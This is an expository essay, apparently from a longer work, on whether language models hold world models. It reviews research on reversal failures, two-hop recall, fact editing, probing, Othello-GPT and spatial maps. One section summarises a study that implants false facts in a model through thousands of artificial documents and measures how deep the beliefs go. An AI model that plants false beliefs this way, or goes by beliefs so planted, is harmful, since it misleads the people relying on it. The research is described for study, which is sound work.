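The orrery is the most instructive of these because it moves correctly without representing gravity, which causes the real motion. Its gears carry Mars around the Sun once every 1.88 years. If someone made the arm that holds Mars twice as long, it would still take 1.88 years, but a real planet at that distance would take about 5.3, because a planet's year grows faster than its distance from the Sun. A simulator that computes gravity would handle this intervention correctly because it would calculate the year from the new orbit, while the orrery has the old year built into its gears.

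The better models also take more work to use. A user can read a map at a glance, but has to crank an orrery into the right starting position. A simulator needs a detailed description of the starting conditions and a lot of computation.

In 2024, Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate text ordinarily, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. The lower placement would explain why editing one fact in a model often leaves related facts unchanged. For example, researchers can alter a network so that it names Sundar Pichai as the chief executive of Apple without changing its representation of Google. Andreas compares this to tearing a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged. Developers now routinely train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps, so current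 systems at their best probably rank higher than between a map and an orrery.

Maps and orreries are tools that need a user. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* asks what plays the part of the user when a model is inside a brain or a machine, and calls the question poorly understood. In a network, the obvious candidate is the rest of the network. If later layers read an internal map and it affects their output, the network meets the exploitation condition without any further user.

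### Do language models know anything?

Yildirim and Paul grant that language models have an unusual kind of knowledge, "instrumental knowledge", which a system has by virtue of its abilities. A language model has instrumental knowledge that a ball on a box is easier to balance than a box on a ball if it can give this answer when asked and can also handle a wide range of other tasks. To have "worldly knowledge", the kind people ordinarily have, the knower must also use a world model to grasp what the sentence is about. For Yildirim and Paul, a world model is a representation that preserves the structure of real processes and captures their causes.

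GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, answered the question correctly ten times out of ten. When the researchers asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works for common phrases and fails for rarer ones. One pair of questions to an old model is weak evidence about language models in general, but the method is sound because replacing "ball" with "sphere" changes the word statistics without changing the physics.

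Yildirim and Paul leave open the possibility that language models have some worldly knowledge. A network has too few weights to store all of its training text, so training has to compress the text, and one way to do that would be to recover the processes the text describes. But there are many other ways, and an accurate world model takes a lot of computation to run. Yildirim and Paul expect a network to acquire only as much of a world model as its common training tasks require. For example, a rough model is enough to tell whether a liquid will flow left or right, but not to trace its path. Translation may need hardly any worldly knowledge, because a system can learn how phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another.

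Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the whole approach. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic; people know things and use these tools. In their view, a language model is also a tool, which performs its users' tasks and has none of its own. They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", because psychologists already use it for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions.

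A paper map only stores information, while a language model also contains the process that turns information into answers. This makes the model more like a map and its reader together, which weakens the comparison with a map alone. Goddu and colleagues believe that knowers need purposes of their own, and whether the combination counts as knowledge may depend on whether they are right. The answer would not change any prediction about what the system will do in an unfamiliar case.

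Their other argument does have consequences for behaviour. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict that green comes next. Someone who also knows that a traffic light outside produces the pattern can tell what would change it. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction can lead to this causal knowledge, and that people learn about causes by acting.

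Goddu and colleagues are right that the lights on the wall alone would never reveal the traffic light. But text is a richer source, because people write down what they did and what happened as a result. A network trained on such reports is trained on the outcomes of many interventions, even though other people carried them out. If Goddu and colleagues' overall argument is right, the network should still be unable to predict the effects of a change that no one has described, except by luck.

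## How language models combine the facts they have learned

Suppose a language model learns the invented fact that Ana Kelso is the mayor of Torvale. If it has learned more than the sentence, it should be able to turn the fact around and name the mayor of Torvale. It should also be able to combine the fact with others. If it learned from a different text that Torvale lies on the river Ild, it should be able to name the river that flows through Kelso's town. If it then learns that Ben Orrin has beaten Kelso in an election for mayor, it should name Orrin as Torvale's mayor and the Ild as the river that flows through Orrin's town. Its answers about which river Torvale lies on and who the mayors of other towns are should stay the same.

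In a world model, these answers would all depend on a few shared items, such as the routes on the town map. A system that answers from such a model should therefore pass all three tests without training on those particular questions.

The reverse question must be fair. "Is the mayor of" can be reversed because a town has only one mayor, but if the fact were that Kelso lives in Torvale, nobody could be expected to answer "Kelso" when asked who lives there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point about the whole line of research, noting that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse.

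### Reversed facts

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models failed the first test almost completely. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings. Some facts always had the name first and others the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts of this kind are reversible.

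When the training text put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings made no difference.

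GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem with real people. It could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities in the test, but when given those parents' names, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This comparison is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving out personal information. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

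GPT-4 easily reverses the sentence about Pfeiffer when it is in the prompt, so it can handle the logic. The problem therefore lies in what training leaves in the weights.

Researchers soon found that other ways of training reduce the problem. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that training models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, also helped a great deal. They argued that more text alone would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare in text and even the whole internet will contain many of them in only one order.

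A model that passes the reverse test might hold one fact that it can use in both directions, or two separate facts, one for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to find out which. Their simplest experiment used an existing dataset of 20,000 facts, built from 1,000 invented entities and 20 reversible relations. The models saw 19,800 of these facts in both directions and the other 200 only forwards. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction still scored near 0% on the reverse of those 200, which a lack of examples is unlikely to explain.

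Models that learned to fill in hidden words scored about 100% on the same questions, but the score fell to 0% when the researchers stopped hiding the first entity in each training sentence. To fill in "[hidden] is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model has to recover the director from the film. This is the reverse question in a different word order, so the successful models had practised it during training.

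Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe found nothing distinctive about the step from a fact to its reverse. In the next-token models trained with hidden words, that step looked like a step to an unrelated fact. This suggests that the models store a fact and its reverse separately, though a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection between them.

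### Two facts at once

A question about the river in Kelso's town is a "two-hop" question because the model has to get from Kelso to Torvale, and then from Torvale to the Ild. Two-hop questions about real facts are a poor test because the answer may appear in the training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay's birthplace is a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on all the single facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included two-hop questions with answers, as examples of the task. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

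The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the two-hop questions if they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Part of the difficulty could be that a network's layers run one after another, so it has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one that holds Hay's birthplace. If training stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the wrong order, which can't explain a score at chance. When Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order, the models still failed.

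They guess that the network stores "Hay" in the wrong form. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches it to output "Hay", but looking up Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, and the activations for the two may be quite different. Writing out the intermediate step solves this because "Hay" is then part of the text the network reads.

The models did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, but a network can then learn to go straight from Russ to Showing without combining the two facts. They also did better than chance when both facts were in the prompt, where they didn't have to recall anything from their weights. Even then, models can fail. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes very simple two-hop questions about birth years, which models had to answer without writing anything down. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and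 a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

The best evidence that models can combine facts without writing out the steps comes from pairing an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. She doesn't exist, so no text could have linked her to the answer. The model was right about 20% of the time. It recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it knew both facts.

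Later models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Few people have had a reason to write that connection down. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5. So the chance-level results from 2024 are a poor guide to how well current models combine facts from their original training, though they may still describe what happens when a model learns two new facts by fine-tuning.

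### After an edit

Changing a fact is a harder test than adding one, because the weights already support the old answers. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three small open models changed facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new facts 97–100% of the time. Shi then asked 213 questions that depended on the new facts, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with Shi's own method.

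| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions right, before the edit | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Two-hop questions right, after ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two-hop questions right, after Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| Similar facts about others still right, after ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| Similar facts about others still right, after Shi's method | 66% | 46% | 62% |

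The fourth row shows the most serious problem with ordinary fine-tuning. It covers facts of the same type about other people and things, which the models had gotten right before the edit. Afterward, they got more than half of them wrong. It is as if teaching a model that Orrin had won in Torvale made it name the wrong mayor for most other towns.

A common benchmark makes edits look more successful than this. Most of its two-hop questions end in the new fact, so the right answer is the word the model was just trained to produce. Models edited by ordinary fine-tuning answer 81–89% of those questions correctly.

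Shi's diagnosis supports the guess about "Hay". Shi took the activations that the original model produces when it reads "Japan" and copied them into the edited model at the point where it had just read "the country she is a citizen of". This raised Qwen2.5's score on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from between 21% and 28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Copying in activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave 20% at most. So the network could still get from a country to its head of state, but the edit had not given it the right country to start from. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence for a related problem, in which a network finds the linking entity but its higher layers often don't use it.

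Shi's method trains the phrase to produce the activations for "Japan" directly. It doesn't train the model on any two-hop questions, yet the edited models combined the new facts better than they had combined their old ones. We would expect this if "Japan" is already a shared item in the network, with a capital, a language and a head of state attached to it. The model could then combine a new fact with these attached facts if the new fact connects to that item, but not if it only makes the model output "Japan".

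### Implanted beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested edits more broadly by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods: stating the false fact in a prompt, altering the model's weights directly, and fine-tuning it on 40,000 artificial news articles, textbooks and other documents from a world in which the fact is true.

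The researchers measured what they call belief depth in three ways. They tested generality with indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested robustness by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having a second model argue with it for four rounds. They also used probes to check whether the model's activations represented the false fact like a true one.

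Direct editing did badly on almost every test. Prompting worked on the indirect tasks, but the model gave up the false fact under pressure. The artificial documents usually produced beliefs that carried over to related tasks and that the model kept when challenged. Asking the model to reason for longer made little difference. A more demanding probe could still distinguish most of the false facts from true ones, but not the most plausible ones.

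These results are much better than those for ordinary edits, but the model may have learned some of the consequences directly from the training text. The documents came from a detailed description of the false world, which included some of the fact's implications. Slocum and colleagues also found that the variety of the documents was an important reason why beliefs generalised. The model probably still had to work out at least part of the answer about a bakery's maintenance budget, because that topic is so remote from the original fact.

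The method was least reliable for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. The law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the same model could find the mistake when the researchers asked it to check a text that stated the law. Both laws were in the weights, and the wording of the question determined which one the model used. Manheim's "fragments" would predict this kind of self-contradiction.

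### Facts that no document states

So far the models have had trouble with facts they were told outright, but they can sometimes do better with facts that nobody stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third determines which is correct. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from City 50337, so no single example revealed much about its location.

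The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time across five hidden cities, without writing out any reasoning. One of these was Paris, labelled "City 50337". The models could also choose a typical local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, even though no training example had mentioned countries or food.

GPT-3.5 essentially failed at this task when it had up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and could not write out its reasoning. Putting the facts in the prompt helps with reversals and two-hop questions, but on this task training on the examples worked better, probably because training can build up an answer gradually from thousands of them.

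The models also learned simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. They could often write a function's definition, such as x + 14, and work backwards from an output to its input, even though the fine-tuning data had no examples of the reverse direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models avoided the reversal curse because they had already learned to invert functions during pre-training.

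When the models had to apply one new function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even after training on examples of such combinations. They were also less accurate about the distances from City 50337 to nearby cities than to far ones, whereas someone who had marked Paris on a map could measure the distance to London as easily as to Sydney.

### One-way recall or no model

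The failures have two common explanations. One is that next-token training rewards recall only in the direction the text runs. The other is that the network has no model of what the text describes, only associations between words.

The first explanation accounts well for the reversal failure. Learning to get from Kelso to Torvale helps the model predict the sentence about Kelso, but learning to get from Torvale to Kelso doesn't, so training doesn't produce the reverse link. When researchers change what the model has to predict, the failure shrinks or disappears. The same reasoning probably explains why the model learned to treat City 50337 as another name for Paris, since doing so improves its predictions on thousands of training examples.

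But this explanation also supports much of the second one. The visitor with the street map did not have to practise walking each street in both directions. A network that has to practise both directions of a fact, and then seems to store them separately, is behaving like the visitor with the list, at least for that fact. People have some one-way knowledge too. Most are slow to recite the alphabet backwards, but they can work out the reverse order from what they remember. GPT-3, when tested in the reverse direction, gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

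But it is too strong to say that language models in general have no world model. A list of associations would have no entry for the food of City 50337 or for the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. Copying one set of activations for "Japan" would correct answers about Japan's head of state only if the network already connected the country to its head of state.

A single network most likely contains both kinds of knowledge. Countries, famous cities and common functions come up so often in training that the network builds something it can reuse, while a rare or new fact may remain a one-way association with a word. If that is right, models should do worst when they must use rare or recently added facts in an unfamiliar order and answer immediately. Putting the facts in the prompt should help with both two-hop questions and reversals. Writing out the steps should help more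 with two-hop questions, because a model that can't get from Pfeiffer to Cruise has no intermediate step to write down. It would have to list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it found a match.

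## Looking for a model inside a network

Answers to reversed and two-hop questions are indirect evidence about what a network contains. Researchers can also search the activations for a world model, but they first have to decide what would count as finding one. Li and colleagues, who came up with the robot vacuum cleaner example, wrote a definition for this purpose. It covers only the state of the world, and they left the effects of actions to future work.

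### From the world to the output

The definition starts with a world, W, which could be a living room or a board game. An observation function, α, turns the world into data, X, such as camera images. The network turns X into an output, Y. Researchers divide the network at some layer. The first part, f₁, computes the activations Z from X, and the second part, f₂, computes Y from Z.

A world model, M, is a simplified picture of W, like a floor plan with a dot for the vacuum cleaner. A person can get to it by looking at the room and marking the machine's position on the plan, which is the function φ₁. A researcher can also get to it by applying a function g to the activations. The activations contain the model if both routes give the same result:

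g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for every state w of the world.

In practice the two sides only have to match approximately, but both g and φ₁ have to be simple. Otherwise a researcher could pick any function g, call its output a model, and find one in every network. A weighted sum usually counts as simple enough for g, and φ₁ should be something a person can understand.

```
X ---f₁---> Z ---f₂---> Y
^           |           |
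α           g           h
|           v           v
W ---φ₁---> M ---φ₂---> A
```

The left half of the diagram is the definition so far. It lets in some trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

A model that a simple function can read from a network's activations is "learned" if no equally simple function could have read it from the input data. A vacuum cleaner whose sensor reports its coordinates would have them in its activations without having learned anything. A model in the data can be less obvious. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed, but a theorem by Floris Takens implies that five successive readings of the angle are generally enough to determine both. A network that receives such readings may have the pendulum's full state in its activations just because it copied its input.

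A model is "emergent" if no simple function could read it from the output either. If engineers had trained the vacuum cleaner to announce its position, finding the position in its activations would be no surprise.

A model is "causal" if the output depends on it in a predictable way. Since the output Y may be very complicated, researchers can pick a simpler aspect of it, A, such as whether the machine turns left. If h is the function that extracts A from Y, some function φ₂ must give the same A from the model alone, so that φ₂(g(z)) = h(f₂(z)). This equation should hold even when researchers alter the activations z, which makes it a formal version of operational use. A model that determines the whole output is causally complete, but Li and colleagues expect to find such models only in networks that perform small artificial tasks, such as adding hours on a clock face.

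Lastly, a model can be "local", meaning it works only for some states of the world. For example, researchers in 2021 tuned a language model on descriptions of a narrow set of situations, and it tracked what was happening in them. They had no evidence that it did anything similar with other text. Li and colleagues suspect that no one will find more than local models in general-purpose systems.

They illustrate the scheme with a 2017 network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's team found that a single neuron in it was one of the best available indicators of whether a review was favourable.

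| Symbol | In the review network |
|---|---|
| W | The reviewers and their feelings |
| α | Writing the reviews and collecting them |
| X | The text of a review so far |
| Z | The activations of the neurons |
| g | Looking at one particular neuron |
| M | The reviewer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | A person labelling the sentiment |
| Y | The next character |
| h and A | A person judging the sentiment of the text that the network writes |

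Here g uses a single neuron, so an equally simple function of the input would use a single character, which reveals nothing about sentiment. The model therefore counts as learned, though this depends on how complex g is allowed to be. If g could be a weighted sum, a fair comparison would allow weighted word counts, and words like "broken" and "refund" would predict sentiment fairly well. The model is also emergent, since one more character doesn't reveal the reviewer's sentiment. It is causal because the network wrote negative text when Radford and colleagues held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. But it isn't complete, because sentiment alone rarely determines the next letter.

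A single number can thus be a world model on this definition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are weak.

### What a probe can find by accident

In most of this research g is a probe. To find out whether a language model represents where places are, researchers run the name of each place through the network and save the activations at its last token. In one layer of a small model, that might be 4,096 numbers. A linear probe predicts the latitude from a weighted sum of these numbers. A computer finds the weights w that minimise

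‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where each row of A holds the activations for one place and y lists the true latitudes. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. The network itself doesn't change. Researchers then test the probe on places that were not among its examples.

A powerful probe may succeed by computing the answer itself. Suppose the activations held only a copy of the moves in a board game. A large neural network used as a probe could learn to replay the game and output the position of every piece, even though the original network had never computed those positions.

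A control task measures how well a probe would do without anything the network has learned. Drawing on work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and training a new probe on the result. If the new probe does just as well, the original probe's success is no evidence that the network learned anything.

Controls don't show whether the network uses the information. With thousands of activations available, even a simple probe may find a combination that tracks a fact about the world but that the network doesn't use. Researchers need an intervention to rule this out. They can use the probe to guide it, adjusting the activations until the probe's output indicates a different state.

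### A board that nobody mentioned

The best-known case is a network that learned the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

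In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on move lists from 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of moves, with each playable square represented by one of 60 tokens. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, or that the square C4 is next to B4. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

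Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all. To make sure, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error rate on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network but about 25% of the time on an untrained one, so the extra layer alone does not explain the low error rate.

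In the intervention experiments, the researchers adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Half of the 2,000 test boards were positions that no legal game can reach. The network did just as well on these, with an average of 0.06 errors per position. A table of move sequences would have no entry for such boards.

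Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear one in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white, and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

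The colours had been hard to read because the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. No weighted sum of the disc's label and whose turn it is can give the colour, since "mine" counts in favour of black on one turn and against it on the next. "Mine" and "yours" is a sensible code for a network that has to find legal moves for both players, because Othello's rules are the same for each.

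The new encoding also made interventions easier. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding one set of numbers to the activations in each layer. The table gives the average number of errors per position, counting both legal moves the network missed and illegal moves it predicted.

| Study | Change to the board | Errors without the intervention | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Flip a disc, on a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
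| Li and colleagues | Flip a disc, on a board that it can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flip a disc in the second half of a game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, which shouldn't happen if the network always used its board to find legal moves. By then most of the squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. Interventions on the board still worked in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcut.

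### A model made of heuristics

These experiments did not show how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a research training programme, found many narrow rules, each tied to a few squares. One is roughly "if the opponent has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

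The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and the researchers found 610 neurons that each respond almost perfectly to one pattern or a small group of them. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because moves to edges and corners are more often legal late in the game. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the heuristics.

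A reader of the report doubted that this kind of network could work out the board much more neatly. People replay a game one move at a time and work out each board from the one before. Othello-GPT completes its board for a move only in its later layers, and its earlier layers can't use that board when they process the next move. They have to work from partly computed boards, and rules that are usually right are one way to do that.

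There is a good case that Othello-GPT has a model of the game. The definition requires the board to be in the activations and to affect the output, regardless of how it got there. When researchers flip one disc in the activations, the network changes its predictions for all the moves that depend on it, much as the visitor with the street map found new routes after crossing out one street.

The case against the network having a world model is that it uses hundreds of rules for flipping discs, while the game has only one. That rule works the same way on every square, and a programmer could write it in a few lines. If the players agreed that diagonal lines no longer counted, the programmer would change one line, but the network would need changes in many places. The network also occasionally makes illegal moves, which the short program would never do.

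Both answers are right, one about the state and the other about the transitions. Othello-GPT has a model of the state, because its predictions draw on one shared representation of the board. Its knowledge of the transitions, or how each move changes the board, looks like a collection of heuristics. Such a network should predict well on unusual boards, as it did in the interventions, but badly under new rules.

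Some game-playing networks do not use the board that a probe finds in them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games and had them play against an opponent that chose legal moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. For all 12 networks trained on random games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in fewer games than an opponent that played at random, although it should have provoked many if the networks relied on the probe's board. In the networks with ordinary training on the largest datasets, more than 80% of the illegal moves it provoked were also illegal on the probe's board, so the networks contained the correct information but did not act on it.

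This is weaker evidence against a model than it seems, because the probes read only the last layer, and by then a network may have finished using its representation of the board. In Othello-GPT, the probe's error rate rises from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth and last. Balogh and Jelasity also did not edit the board representation in the middle layers, the intervention that worked in Othello.

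### Maps of the real world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of 39,585 places and the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On names the probes had not been trained on, those for the largest model scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. They scored only 0.36 for places within New York City.

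Gurnee and Tegmark noticed a possible flaw in their method. If the network only represented which country each place is in, the probe could learn the coordinates of each country and put every French place in the middle of France, so the map would be in the probe rather than the network. To test this, they trained probes with one country missing and tested them on that country. The predictions got worse but stayed well above chance, and the probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not the right place. They considered this weak evidence for a map. They also found a neuron that tracked dates, and holding it at different values could change the decade in which the model placed a song, film or book.

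Li and colleagues objected that such a map might not be learned in their sense. Nearby places tend to appear in text with the same words, so a table of how often words occur together already contains a rough map that a weighted sum can extract.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of the result this could explain. He replaced Llama's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed set of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The embeddings scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on the same places, while the smallest Llama-2 model scored about 0.88. He also identified some of the clues in the text. The names of eastern places had embeddings close to those of British spellings such as "learnt", the names of western places were close to those of American universities, and the names of southern places were close to "dengue".

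Much of Llama's advantage came from placing locations in the right country. A predictor that was given each place's country and always guessed that country's average coordinates scored at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent during training, both Llama and the word embeddings did worse on it than a constant guess.

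The continent test is very demanding, however. A probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far from any it has seen, and a network with a good map could fail if its coordinates don't extend in a straight line. Longitude is also a loop, but a linear probe treats 179° east and 179° west as almost a full circle apart. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs that embeddings of place names do follow the loop. Another of Barenholtz's results supports a map finer than a list of countries. He removed everything from Llama's activations that depended on the country and trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, its predictions correlated with the true latitudes at about 0.55, which a list of countries couldn't explain.

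Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed why word statistics produce maps at all. They assume that the probability of finding words i and j near each other is

P<sub>ij</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> P<sub>j</sub> C(d<sub>ij</sub>),

where P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> measure how common the words are, and C depends only on the distance d<sub>ij</sub> between the things they name. For months, this means that April and May appear together about as often as September and October, allowing for how common each word is. They proved that word embeddings trained on such text will arrange the months in a circle, with month m at a point proportional to (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)). For places, similar waves across the map allow a weighted sum to recover latitude and longitude. The same shapes appear in large language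 models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, including the one that arranges musical chords in the circle of fifths.

The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season, which gives the text the same circular structure as the year. This makes the circle look less like a collection of separate facts about pairs of months.

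The objection about word statistics explains where the map comes from, but it doesn't show that there is no map. Whether the map counts as learned depends on the data. The name "Tokyo" doesn't contain the city's coordinates, and the network never receives a table of word counts, so it has to build the map from billions of sentences. But simpler methods build a rough map from the same sentences, so only the additional detail in Llama's map is evidence that a language model does more than they do.

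There is less evidence that language models use these maps. When Chen and colleagues pushed cities' activations away from their true coordinates, damage to the activations could explain the effects. Interventions on scenes described in a prompt have produced more specific changes. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), changing the activations that represented an object's position led the model to name the new direction, though this worked better for "left of" than for "in front of". Interventions in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also changed models' answers in the expected way, but the features used for relations between objects, for orientation and for coordinates hardly overlapped. These results look like evidence of several local models rather than one general model of space.

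Barenholtz suggests testing language models on places whose names suggest the wrong location. The experiment with "City 50337" came close to this because the label had no associations with France that could have led GPT-3.5 to Paris. The model must therefore have used some of the information it already had about where the other cities are.

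## Judging a model from behaviour: the Manhattan taxi experiments

Probes and interventions need access to a network's activations, which outsiders often don't have. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests that need only the network's outputs. They trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded from their outputs that none had a coherent map of the streets. Two years later, other researchers looked inside the best of these networks and found a good map.

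### Same place, same continuations

Suppose a traveller starts at A1 in the town with nine intersections. "East, south" and "south, east" both lead to B2, so any continuation that is possible after one route must also be possible after the other. "West, north" is possible after both, and "east, east" is impossible after both because there is no road for the second move. If a system allows a continuation after one route but not after the other, it isn't treating the two as routes to the same place.

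Routes to different places must differ in at least one possible continuation. In the small town, a single move is always enough to tell two intersections apart, because no two have streets in the same directions. A ten-by-ten grid is harder, because all 64 of its inner intersections allow all four moves. An examiner needs three moves to distinguish between intersections two and three blocks from the eastern edge, because "east, east, east" is possible only from the one three blocks away.

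The general principle is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. In the simplest description of such a system, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. Researchers can therefore test whether a system keeps track of states without looking for them inside it.

The theorem also shows why checking that a network's next move is legal isn't enough to establish that it has recovered the rules. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it breaks the rules only when it picks a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states. A network that gave exactly the right set of legal moves after every possible sequence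 would have recovered all the rules, but one that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of them.

### Compression and distinction

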